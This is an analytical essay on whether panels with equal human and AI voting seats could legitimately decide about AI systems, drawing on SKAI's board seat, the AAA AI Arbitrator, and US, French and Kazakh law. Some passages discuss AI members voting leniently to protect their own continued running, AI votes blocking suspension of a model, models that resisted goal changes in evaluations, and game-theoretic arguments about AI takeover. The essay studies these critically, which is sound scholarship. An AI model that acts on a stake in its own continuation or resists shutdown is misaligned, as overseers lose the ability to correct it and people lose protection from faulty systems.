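# Equal human and AI seats on oversight panels: can they legitimise decisions by and about AI?

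## What an equal-seat panel is and what legitimacy would require

An equal-seat panel makes binding decisions and has the same number of human and AI voting members. It is the strongest of several proposals to give AI systems a say in decisions about AI, such as whether a company may keep running a model or whether a model's rulings on people should stand.

Suppose a panel has three human members and three AI members, each with one vote. It must decide whether a model called M, which a company has already deployed to the public, may keep operating, and the company must obey the decision. A motion needs four votes to pass, so it must have support from at least one human and at least one AI member, and a 3–3 split defeats it. M has no seat on the panel, but the design allows the AI members to come from M's developer or to be closely related to M.

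No panel with equal human and AI seats seems to exist. Nine English-language searches of the web, the news and research preprints on 4 December 2026 found none in operation, though they could have missed one that works in another language or does not publicise itself. A few companies, among them Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, have given an AI system a board seat and a vote, but Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, quotes a board recruiter who calls this "very uncommon". *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys five AI governance systems for blockchain organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens, and finds none in use with real stakes.

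Designs are easier to find. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) discusses rules for "mixed boards" of people and autonomous AI systems, with separate versions of each rule for the people and the AI systems. Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026) favourably reviews a law article by Zhaoyi Li that proposes putting an AI agent in a director-like role. LORI's *JuryJudgment Module*, a self-published scheme that carries little weight, seats five AI jurors beside one human, who settles a 3–3 split. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a design goal that caps AI voting power at a fixed fraction of the total. Any cap below one half would rule out equal-seat panels, including the panel of six.

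### Decisions by M and decisions about M

Suppose M screens applications for housing benefit and turns one down, and a panel reviews the refusal. The decision affects the applicant, and the panel is reviewing M's output, so an AI member of the panel need have no more at stake than a judge who hears an appeal from another court. Stone and Mittelstadt's *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses a similar case, in which American judges have consulted COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, when deciding whom to hold before trial. This gave the tool's maker, Northpointe, influence over a decision that had belonged to the state. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes representatives for people in the applicant's position.

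If the question is instead whether M may keep operating, the panel is acting on M rather than checking a decision M made. This could matter to M only if M has interests, which nobody has established for present systems. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system, Emma, whose cognitive makeup resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma is subject to legal, political and economic rules like everyone else but has no say over any of them. If M were like Emma, M would be a party to the decision about its suspension and would have a complaint if the panel ignored its side.

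The AI members are not M, but a ruling on M could also affect them, because they are the same sort of system. If the panel holds that a company must suspend any model after two unexplained failures, that rule could later apply to each AI member. An AI member with a stake in its own continued running therefore has a stake in the vote. So does an AI member whose developer wants it to keep running, which requires no assumption about machine minds. *Toward Web 4.0* raises a related worry that once AI agents hold enough votes in a blockchain organisation, the results may reflect the preferences of a few model operators rather than those of the community. Human members can also have stakes, such as shares in M's developer or fear of losing a job, but the panel cannot vote to switch them off.

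Real cases will mix decisions by AI with decisions about AI. If a review of M's benefit decisions finds that one refusal in ten was wrong, that finding becomes the main evidence for a motion to suspend M. An AI member that expects the motion has a reason to be lenient in the review.

### A vote and its substitutes

An AI system with a seat on the panel has a vote that counts towards the decision. It could also take part in weaker ways, and anyone who defends AI seats has to explain why these are not enough.

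Advising is the most common role. Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* describes an AI Arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute settlement. The system analyses the case and writes a draft, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the award. Pippa Begg, whose firm sells AI software to boards, told Birchall that an AI system might eventually interrupt a meeting to say that it disagrees, but that a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap". Human experts can have the same advisory role. The European Commission recruited 60 of them to a panel that alerts and advises the office in charge of the EU's AI Act.

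Advice is weak because its recipients can ignore it. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for AI and policing. Schuett (2023), in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, recounts that nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones. But advice can also function almost like a vote. According to a fund-services executive in Birchall's article, some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If a board splits evenly and agrees to follow the AI, the AI has decided the matter, even if its role is formally advisory.

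A right to be heard would let M, or its developer on its behalf, answer the allegations and propose a lesser remedy, and the panel would have to consider the answer before voting. This guards against a decision made in ignorance but gives M no share in the decision, just as courts hear defendants without seating them on the jury.

Another option is trusteeship, in which a human speaks or votes for M's interests, much as a guardian acts for a small child. Six humans, three of them trustees for AI systems, could in principle weigh the same interests as the equal-seat panel of six. But the trustee has to know what M's interests are, and may have only M's own statements to go on. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers the reverse arrangement, in which AI systems represent people in lawmaking that those people lack the capacity to deal with themselves. Even there, it doubts that we would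 want AI participation to replace human participation entirely.

### Arbitration and audit

Arbitration settles a dispute between parties. The panel arbitrates if, for example, an association of benefit claimants and M's operator agree to let it settle their dispute over compensation. An audit checks conduct against a standard. The panel audits if a regulator has capped wrongful refusals at two per cent and the panel samples M's decisions to see whether M exceeded the cap.

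Equal seats look most natural in arbitration, where each party commonly picks an arbitrator, but an equal split between humans and AI systems would not match the two sides of the compensation dispute, because the claimants and the company are both on the human side. An arbitrator picked by a party is also not supposed to act as that party's delegate. The case for an equal split is even weaker in audit, which has no sides to balance. An audit of a bank does not become fairer when half the auditors come from banks, and an AI seat on an audit panel would likewise have to be justified by competence.

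The nearest thing to an audit body in arbitration is itself a proposal. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Ethical Review Committees and the Future of Responsible AI in International Arbitration* describes a committee that would judge whether an arbitrator's use of AI had gone from permissible help to improper delegation. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a claimant alleged such delegation, saying the arbitrator had relied too heavily on ChatGPT to draft the award. The committee would include senior arbitrators or retired judges because they understand procedural fairness.

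To decide whether M may keep operating, the panel must find out whether M broke a standard and then weigh the claims of the developer, the users who depend on M and the people M has harmed.

### Being legitimate and seeming so

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others have reason to accept as binding, even when they disagree with it. If the panel is legitimate and suspends M, a customer who relies on M and thinks the suspension foolish still has reason to go along with it. Philosophers developed the idea for states, but the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* applies it to governing organisations as small as a municipality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* reports that recent writers tend to find it too narrow to restrict the idea to states. It seems reasonable to apply it also to a panel with the power to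 switch off a widely used model.

Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a decision-maker as entitled to decide. Researchers measure it with surveys and experiments. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that without this belief, compliance becomes fragile and relies on surveillance and the threat of force. But people can be mistaken about who deserves their trust. Stone and Mittelstadt give the examples of Volkswagen and Enron, which seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect worse mistakes with automated systems, whose use conveys an illusion of objectivity. An equal split between human and AI members also looks fair, and people may accept a panel for that reason before anyone has asked who chose its members.

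Conversely, Starke and Lünich (2020) warn in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* that citizens may reject a system as illegitimate even when it works fairly and openly and gives good results.

What would make the panel legitimate in fact? Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a question of who holds power, which the philosopher Seth Lazar separates from how they use it and for what ends. Suppose you have a fine record as an investor, care about your friend, and would manage their money better than they do and with scrupulous fairness. You still have no right to take over the account. If this view is correct, proof that AI members judge M's safety more accurately than humans do would not by itself entitle them to a vote.

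Other theorists disagree, holding that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. On that view, accuracy counts directly toward legitimacy. This dispute matters because the most natural argument for an AI seat is that AI systems would be good at the work.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union classify legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input, which is participation by the people, from output, which is how well the results work for the people. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argued for a third source, throughput, which is the process of governing with the people that takes place between input and output. Schmidt assesses throughput by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Equal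 seats could strengthen all three sources of legitimacy.

For input legitimacy, an equal-seat panel is meant to include everyone the decision affects. Human seats keep people involved, and AI seats add a group that has so far had no say. But Stone and Mittelstadt, who ground legitimacy in democratic authorisation, require each individual to have the same capacity to affect the outcome as any other. A panel with three human and three AI seats gives equal weight to two groups, not to the individuals in them. The human seats represent billions of people, while the number of AI systems the other seats represent depends on whether a million running copies of one model count as a million or as one. No election has chosen any of the six members. Abiri adds that AI systems lack grounding in any particular political community, whose shared norms are part of what gives a human official authority. This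 makes it hard to say whom an AI member represents.

The potential benefits for throughput are more concrete. Because a motion needs four votes, each side must persuade at least one member of the other, so the two sides have to exchange reasons. AI members could also read every log that M has produced, which no human member has time to do. That would help with inclusiveness and perhaps with efficacy. Transparency would probably suffer. Abiri describes opacity at two levels, in the factors behind a single decision and in the system's general assumptions, and an AI member's written reasons may not match what produced its vote. Accountability would suffer too, if only because the law cannot hold an AI member personally responsible. These are serious drawbacks, since good results do little to make up for a hearing that nobody could follow.

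The case for output legitimacy is that the panel would make better decisions. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* suggests a tribunal of several AI models with different training histories, so that their leanings average out and the result gains legitimacy. The arithmetic supports this if the models' errors are independent. With three such AI members, each right 80 per cent of the time, the probability that at least two are right is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 per cent. If they are three copies of one model and err together, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, so the two extra seats add nothing to accuracy.

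Most of this gain is available without a vote. Three AI advisers could read the same logs and reach the same 90 per cent, and the humans could act on their advice. In 2020, Starke and Lünich tested a "hybrid" arrangement of this advisory kind, in which politicians chose among options that an AI system suggested. Their 572 respondents rated its process and results no lower than those of the existing system. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, warns that delegating governance to AI systems may undermine its legitimacy, and taking advice from them delegates less than giving them a vote.

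Judged by output, then, the AI members' vote helps only where the humans would have ignored good advice, as Axon's management ignored its board. It does harm when the AI members are wrong and block a sound motion. The gain might outweigh the harm in a review of M's benefit decisions, if the AI members are three unlike models with little at stake. The balance looks much worse when the motion is to suspend M, because three AI members were better than one only because their errors were independent, and a shared interest would push those errors in the same direction. A defender of AI seats in that case has to argue from input instead, claiming that AI systems are entitled to take part whether or not they improve the result.

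## Where AI systems hold seats today, and what the law allows

SKAI, which has a seat on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is the AI system that has come closest to a binding vote. The fund holds large stakes in national companies such as the airline Air Astana, and its board decides matters like when to issue bonds. SKAI has one of the eight seats, so this is not an equal-seat panel. But the panel of six needs three AI members with valid votes, and SKAI's case helps show whether an AI system can cast even one valid vote.

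### SKAI's seat and its record

The government of Kazakhstan is the sole shareholder of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna and elects its directors. It elected SKAI, an AI system, on 26 September 2025, and the fund presented the system to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana on 2 October. In its launch statement, *First in the Region* (2025), the fund called SKAI an independent board member with voting rights. Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that SKAI would be able to vote on strategic and financial decisions.

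SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, and the fund has given it the board's decisions from 2008 onwards to analyse. The computer it runs on belongs to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. That is an odd arrangement for an independent director, since the board oversees the portfolio.

Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, reported that SKAI would join its first meeting "under a testing regime". It is unclear whether its vote counted during the test, or when the test ended. The meeting took place on 17 October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). In the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reports that the fund bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers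 in nine months, up from 411 billion a year earlier. The account also gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period, which looks like an error, though it is unclear whether SKAI or the press office made it. It mentions no vote by SKAI or anyone else.

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, which lists each member's attendance but not their votes. The board decides by simple majority.

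We can still infer something about voting from the attendance figures. In 2025 the board met in person five times and held 16 "absentee" meetings, in which directors vote by ballot without gathering. If SKAI took part in six meetings, at least one was an absentee meeting, and directors normally take part in those by returning a ballot. So either somebody submitted a ballot for SKAI, or the fund counted it as taking part without one.

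SKAI, an AI system, sits with seven humans on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. In May 2026 the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) announced the election of a new director, Nurlan Baibazarov. Its notice, *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), puts the size of the resulting board at "eight people". That count includes SKAI, because the *Board of Directors* page of the fund's sustainability report names Baibazarov, six other humans and SKAI. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) had also counted eight members in December 2025, when again only seven were human. The *Board of Directors* page on the fund's website still listed SKAI in August 2026.

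SKAI sits on the board, but its status there is less clear. The fund notified the exchange that SKAI had joined as an independent director, yet the sustainability report includes four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member. At the end of 2025, SKAI was also not on the audit committee or the nomination and remuneration committee. Such committees examine matters before the board votes on them.

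At the launch, the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that technology and people were starting to make decisions together. Samruk-Kazyna's later descriptions are more modest. Its *Annual Report 2025* presents SKAI as a tool for making better-informed decisions, and *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* presents it as a platform the board has used in its work since September 2025. Both descriptions would fit an adviser. The documents record SKAI's election, its place in the count of directors, its attendance and one report on procurement, but they do not show whether it has ever cast a vote or changed a result.

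### Whether Kazakh law allows the appointment

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company, to sit on a board. A separate statute governs the fund and overrides the general law where the two conflict. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a clause in that statute under which the board consists of a chair and members elected by the sole shareholder.

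Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, argues that this clause settles who chooses the directors but not who is eligible, so the general rule still applies. This seems right. A club rule that lets members elect a treasurer does not repeal another rule that the treasurer must be an adult. On the fund's reading, the government could presumably also elect a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

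Under the rules of procedure, a director may not delegate the job, and an absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to make a quorum. SKAI cannot sign a ballot. A court might treat an employee's signature on its behalf as delegation, but if nobody signs, the board has to work out whether SKAI counts towards the quorum. SKAI seems to have taken part in at least one absentee meeting, so the fund must already have dealt with this somehow.

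Ospanov claims only that someone might challenge the board's decisions, not that they are void. A director who was absent or voted against a decision can challenge it if it breaches the law or the company's charter. A shareholder can do the same if the decision also harms the shareholder or the company. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so it is unlikely to bring a challenge. Even so, Ospanov suggests that investors who deal with the fund consider asking for a written promise of compensation, in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's part in it. This is a law firm's cautious advice to potential clients, but a lot could be at stake, because the board can approve deals that involve a quarter or more of the fund's assets.

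International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi made its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer. Aiden follows discussions live and offers analysis and proposals. This is safer than making it a director, because an observer does not have to qualify as one.

### How the AI Arbitrator works

SKAI has a director's title but little visible influence. The AI Arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association (AAA) has no vote, but it does much of the work of deciding a case. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

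Suppose a builder claims that a property owner owes $80,000 for extra work. Under the procedure described in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, both sides first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises this material, and the parties check and correct the summaries. The system then produces an overview of the case, with each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this overview, and the arbitrator sees their comments.

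The parties see nothing more until the award is issued. The system gives the human arbitrator a summary of each key issue to edit. It then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis. Finally, it drafts an award with citations to the record. The arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any necessary changes and issues the award.

Even if the system concludes that the owner owes the $80,000, no award requires the owner to pay until the human arbitrator issues one. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) says that every award belongs to the human arbitrator, who is also responsible for catching the system's mistakes. The parties cannot check how thoroughly the arbitrator reviews the system's draft, because they never see that draft. The AAA reports that cases finish 20–25 per cent faster and cost at least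 35 per cent less. These are its own early figures, and they do not measure whether the awards are right.

### Whether US law allows an AI arbitrator

Under the Federal Arbitration Act, which Congress passed in the 1920s, the winner of an arbitration can ask a court to confirm the award, which makes it enforceable as a court judgment. The court must confirm the award unless one of a few statutory grounds for setting it aside or changing it applies. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement applies to an award made by an AI system with no human arbitrator.

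Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, argue that the Act lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract, because arbitration is voluntary and the parties have wide freedom to decide what counts as a fair procedure. On this view, if a builder and an owner both prefer a cheap, quick answer from a machine, their agreement should be enough, and nobody has to decide first whether the machine is a person. Imre Szalai, a law professor, adds that the merchants behind the Act wanted an efficient way to settle disputes, which AI arbitration would give them.

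Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, replies that agreeing to be bound by a decision does not make it arbitration. The builder and the owner can agree to be bound by what an AI system decides, just as they could agree to be bound by a coin toss. Under the Act, however, courts may confirm only arbitration awards, so the winner would have only a claim under the contract.

Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* argues that an AI system's decision does not count as an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. The argument relies on the Act's wording and deliberately avoids any claim about whether machines can reason or judge. The Supreme Court now reads a statute's words as people understood them when Congress passed it, and dictionaries from 1910 and 1913 define an arbitrator as a person. The Act also provides for arbitrators to sign summonses and for witnesses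 to attend before them. It lets a court set aside an award because the arbitrators were partial, corrupt or guilty of misconduct, which are human failings.

The argument from human failings is the least convincing. A court can also set aside an award that a party obtained by fraud, or one that goes beyond the arbitrators' powers, and both grounds make sense whether a human or an AI wrote the award. If a developer trained a model to favour the developer's own customers, it would be fair to call the model "partial" too. But the dictionaries and the rest of the text still suggest that an arbitrator is a human.

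Supporters of AI arbitration can answer that the Act never defines "arbitrator", so the parties can decide what the word covers. Evans thinks an undefined word keeps the ordinary meaning it had when the Act was passed. Evans also relies on *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for court review of an award by contract. If parties cannot change that part of the Act, they presumably cannot change the meaning of "arbitrator" either.

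On the wording of the Act alone, Evans and Letters Blogatory have the better argument, at least before the present Supreme Court. Their opinions are not independent, however, because Evans and the blog's author began by working on a joint article. The blog's author is reluctant to predict that the argument would win in court, because judges have sometimes given too much weight to the parties' freedom in order to promote arbitration. Evans reports a middle position from another law professor, David Horton. Horton thinks the Act covers only decisions by a person, so each state may make its own rule, and an AI arbitrator could be lawful in some states but not others.

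Evans accepts the AAA's system because a human arbitrator with the relevant expertise can reject the draft and takes responsibility for the award. Letters Blogatory considers it probably lawful. Neither discusses a tribunal with both human and AI members, but one of Evans's constitutional arguments is relevant. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult an algorithm's risk scores in sentencing, provided the judge kept the final say. On the panel of six, the humans lack the final say, because three AI votes can defeat a motion that all three humans support.

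### France's natural-person rule

French law is more explicit, at least for domestic cases. Article 1450 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires an arbitrator to be a natural person with full legal capacity (Lee, Dessault and colleagues, 2025, *International Arbitration 2025*). A French association of benefit claimants and a French operator of M could therefore not appoint AI arbitrators in a domestic dispute, even if both wanted to.

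The rule for international arbitration is looser. Article 1508 lets the parties name the arbitrators in their agreement or set out how to appoint them, and it does not repeat the natural-person requirement. If M's operator were American and the arbitration counted as international, the parties would face no express ban in these articles.

That does not amount to permission. A French court might still hold that an arbitrator has to be human, or refuse to uphold the award on public policy grounds. The winner might also need to enforce the award in another country, where the courts could disagree. Letters Blogatory leaves open whether American courts would have to enforce a foreign award made by an AI system under the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing arbitration awards across borders.

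### Bills against AI directors

Some American legislators want to bar AI systems from holding office in companies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill from the 2025–2026 session, would prohibit an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in any "similar role", and would void any such appointment. Missouri's HB 1769 is another bill aimed at AI officers and directors. A bill binds nobody until it becomes law, but ordinary company law can raise the same obstacle without mentioning AI, as Kazakhstan's natural-person rule shows.

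The Ohio bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood, though a legislature's declaration cannot settle whether they have interests. It would make an AI system's owner or user responsible for harm the system causes and void any attempt to hold the system itself liable.

Whether the Ohio text would cover the panel of six depends on how the panel is set up. An AI seat looks very much like a "similar role" if M's developer creates the panel as an internal committee with power to overrule the managers, or if the six members are the governing board of a non-profit organisation. The ban would probably not apply to a tribunal that two parties appoint for a single dispute, because its members do not hold office in a company or other legal entity. Even then, the text's denial of personhood could help anyone arguing that an arbitrator must be a person.

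The bill does not cover decisions that an AI director has already helped make. A void appointment might invalidate every decision the director took part in, or only those that depended on the director's vote.

### What happens to the panel if AI votes are void

If SKAI's vote on Samruk-Kazyna's board were invalid, the damage would probably be limited. When all eight members vote, SKAI can change the result only if the seven humans split 4–3. If five humans support a decision, it has a majority of the board without SKAI, though a court could still object to how the board reached it.

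The panel of six has no such margin, because its four-vote threshold stops the humans from passing a motion without an AI vote. If a court rules that AI votes do not count but keeps the threshold, every order the panel has made becomes invalid.

A court could instead treat the three humans as the whole panel, so that two votes would be enough. This would uphold some decisions and reverse others, as the table shows for a motion to suspend M.

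| Votes to suspend M | Panel's own rule: four of six | AI votes void, four still needed | AI votes void, two of three humans enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 human, 0 AI | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 3 human, 1 AI | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 2 human, 2 AI | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 1 human, 3 AI | Passes | Fails | Fails |

In the first row, the panel's own rule lets M keep operating, but a court that discarded the AI votes and let the human majority decide would suspend M. M's developer could fairly object that it never agreed to a panel of three humans. In the last row, the developer has a strong reason to challenge the AI seats, because M's suspension depends on them. Either way, the losing side gets a second chance in court, which is a serious problem for a panel whose decisions are supposed to bind people.

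A contract could avoid some of these legal limits. M's developer could promise an association of benefit claimants that it will suspend M whenever four of the panel's six members vote to do so. Evans and Letters Blogatory both accept that people may agree to abide by an AI system's decision, so their arguments don't rule out such a promise. If the developer broke it, the association would have to sue for breach of contract instead of asking a court to confirm an award. The contract would bind only its parties, so it could not give the panel authority over other developers. It also could not let a regulator delegate to the panel a decision that the law reserves for officials.

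The panel's designers could also protect its decisions by making the AI votes dispensable. For example, the rules could let the human votes decide if a court finds the AI votes invalid. The AI members could then block a motion only until somebody took the matter to court. Alternatively, the human members could adopt the panel's result as their own and issue it, as the AAA's arbitrators do with a draft. They would have to be free to reject the result, or their approval would be a formality of the kind Evans warns against.

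A panel probably needs legislation that expressly allows AI arbitrators if its AI votes are to count equally and courts are to enforce its decision as an arbitration award. Evans thinks that Congress could pass such a law but should require the parties to agree specifically to a decision by AI, since a standard arbitration clause would not be enough. The system would also have to give reasons that a court could review, and the law would have to specify who is responsible for the system. Evans suggests that Congress might still reserve some disputes for humans, including civil rights claims.

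## The argument that AI systems are owed a vote

Legislators could make AI votes valid, but they would need a reason. If the only reason is that AI members would judge well, legislators could get most of the benefit from AI advisers without giving them a vote. A defender of AI seats therefore needs an argument that people owe AI systems a vote, or at least have good reason to grant one, even if the vote doesn't improve the panel's decisions.

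### A say for those whom the decision affects

The most familiar argument comes from democratic theory:

1. Anyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Suspending M would affect M's interests.
3. So M should have a say in whether the panel suspends it.

In *Stakes Without Voice*, a self-published working paper, Farzulla (2026) points out that this principle does not mention species. It links a decision to whoever has something at stake in it. Farzulla concludes that excluding AI systems requires justification, but not that they should participate fully.

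Whether suspension affects M's interests depends on what counts as an interest. If having goals is enough, suspension would set back M's interests. But a virus would then have an interest in spreading, and that doesn't entitle it to a say in policy. Democratic theorists usually mean the interests of beings that can think or feel. If feeling is enough, dogs and newborn babies qualify, and M qualifies only if it has experiences. If a being must also be able to plan its own life, babies don't qualify, but it would be absurd to conclude that governments may ignore what happens to them.

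It makes more sense to set two separate conditions for owing a being a vote. The being has to matter for its own sake, or we owe it nothing, and it has to be able to judge the question, or a vote is no use to it. A dog meets only the first condition, while present AI models may meet only the second. They can read the evidence about M and write a competent opinion on it, but nobody knows whether anything matters to them.

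Some theorists prefer to give a say to everyone a decision binds, rather than everyone it affects. A Canadian can lose her job because of American tariffs, but she does not have to obey American law, so on this view she has no claim to vote in American elections. M's case is weak here too, because the panel's order binds the company, which must switch M off. The order doesn't require M to do anything, just as an order to demolish an unsafe building binds only its owner.

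A legislature could change this by making AI systems legal persons and placing duties on them directly. If legal status were all that mattered, though, an AI system's claim to a vote would depend on whatever the legislature enacted, and a law like the Ohio bill, which denies AI systems personhood, would end it. On a more demanding view, a rule binds only those who can follow it and recognise its authority. Present systems can follow many rules, but it is much harder to tell whether they recognise authority, because a model trained to write "I accept the ruling" will write it whether or not it recognises the ruling's authority.

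*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind like an adult human's. It argues that excluding her from politics plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents with her capacities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements they live under. But Emma is a computer emulation of a human brain in a story set in 2080, so the argument is about a possible future system.

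The same work makes a more cautious claim about the near-term successors of today's models. It holds that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that a system has interests comparable to a human's, developers would have to justify treatment that could harm it. They could do so without giving the system a vote.

### Living under someone else's unchecked power

Another argument comes from republican political theory, which treats freedom as not being at someone else's mercy:

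1. It is wrong to hold someone under a power that you can use however you like, even if you use it kindly.
2. Developers hold such a power over their AI systems.
3. A vote would check that power.
4. So AI systems should have a vote.

The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. The master never beats him, but nothing would stop the master from starting tomorrow. Farzulla applies this to AI systems whose developers treat them well. A developer might promise to keep a system running in good conditions, but if it could withdraw that promise at any time, the developer would still have the same power over the system. Kind treatment therefore does not answer this argument, though it might answer one about welfare.

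Developers have this sort of power over present systems, since they can retrain, copy or delete a model more or less as they please. But a mechanic has just as much power over a spanner and does it no wrong. The argument applies to M only if M is a someone. Farzulla thinks current AI agents already show partial signs of being someone, such as persistence and pursuing goals over time, but does not claim to have validated these signs as a test.

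Checking a power is also different from giving someone a vote. A statute and a court protect a tenant from eviction at the landlord's whim, even though the tenant does not sit on the court. Similarly, even an all-human panel would stop M's developer from acting entirely as it liked. A defender of AI seats can answer that humans as a group would still have unchecked power over AI systems, because humans would write the statute and staff the court. This is a fair point, since a minority whose rights depend on the majority's goodwill is not very secure.

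However, the same argument applies to the people M makes decisions about. Suppose M wrongly refuses housing benefit to thousands of applicants. On the panel of six, the three humans cannot suspend M unless at least one AI member agrees. If it is wrong to leave M at the mercy of humans, it is also wrong to leave the applicants at the mercy of a system that humans can stop only with the consent of other AI systems. The applicants can make this complaint even if the AI members are well-meaning, for the same reason that the enslaved person can complain about a kind master.

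### Giving AI systems less reason to resist

The last argument appeals to human safety:

1. AI systems with no recognised stake in human institutions have reason to resist human control.
2. A recognised stake would give them something to lose, and so less reason to resist.
3. A vote is a recognised stake.
4. So humans should give AI systems a vote.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the first two steps in detail, but they argue for different rights. They model humans and advanced AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

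Suppose, for illustration, that if both sides stay peaceful, each gets 3. If one attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, since it gets 4 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against an attacker. So both attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

If humans give AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, peace becomes better for the AI side and worse for the human side, which can no longer replace a faulty system at will. If the right is worth 2, peace is now worth 5 to the AI side, so it no longer gains from attacking peaceful humans. But peace is worth only 1 to the humans, who can still get 4 by attacking. Making the right stronger or weaker doesn't help, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Salib and Goldstein argue that such rights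 often fail for this reason, and because humans cannot credibly promise to keep honouring them as AI systems become more capable.

Trade is different because both sides gain. For example, people might supply computing power and an AI system might supply a cure for a cancer. If the prospect of continued trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 8, while attacking a peaceful partner still brings 4. Each side then does best to stay peaceful as long as it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

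This package does not include a vote on the panel, and a vote on a motion to suspend M looks more like the right against shutdown than like trade. When the AI members gain the power to block the motion, the humans lose the power to pass it alone. The promise of a vote would also be hard to rely on, since a legislature that created AI seats could abolish them.

AI seats might be easier to justify in contract disputes. A contract is worth little to an AI system that expects human judges to side with the human party. A mixed tribunal could make human promises more believable, and so make trade more valuable. This is a decent argument for some AI seats in disputes between AI systems and people, if AI systems ever have contracts to enforce. It doesn't support letting AI members block safety decisions.

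*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that granting AI systems more freedoms could reduce their incentive to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly. It also warns that those freedoms could make a takeover easier, because the systems would start from a stronger position. Control over whether models stay switched on would give them such a position.

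This argument is mostly about the future. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, but the conflict they model involves systems that are at least as capable as humans and can carry out long plans. If the argument succeeds, humans have a reason to offer votes as part of a bargain, as a government might offer seats to a rebel group to end a war. It does not show that people *owe* AI systems anything. It would apply equally to a capable machine with no experiences whose goals conflicted with ours.

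### Protection without a vote

If M does have interests and suspension would harm them, the panel should take those interests into account. This does not imply that M, or any other AI system, should help make the decision.

Farzulla reports the political theorist David Miller's objection that having interests at stake does not explain why someone should get a right to participate rather than a right to protection. The philosophers Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen go further, arguing that nobody has satisfactorily justified the step from "affected by" to "entitled to participate in". Farzulla does not claim to have an answer.

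Having a stake in a decision does not by itself entitle someone to a vote on it. In a custody dispute, the baby may have more at stake than anyone else, and the court should put its welfare first, but the baby has no vote. A baby cannot judge the question, but even a competent adult may have no right to vote on a decision that affects her. If a restaurant's kitchen fails a hygiene inspection, the owner could lose her livelihood. She is entitled to see the evidence, reply to it and appeal, but not to vote on whether the restaurant closes, because the inspection exists to protect her customers.

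M's position is much closer to the restaurant owner's than to that of a citizen voting in an election. A defender of AI votes can reply that the owner can vote for the politicians who write the hygiene laws, while M has no say at any level. That difference would support AI representation in writing the rules about AI, but the panel's job is to apply those rules to a particular model.

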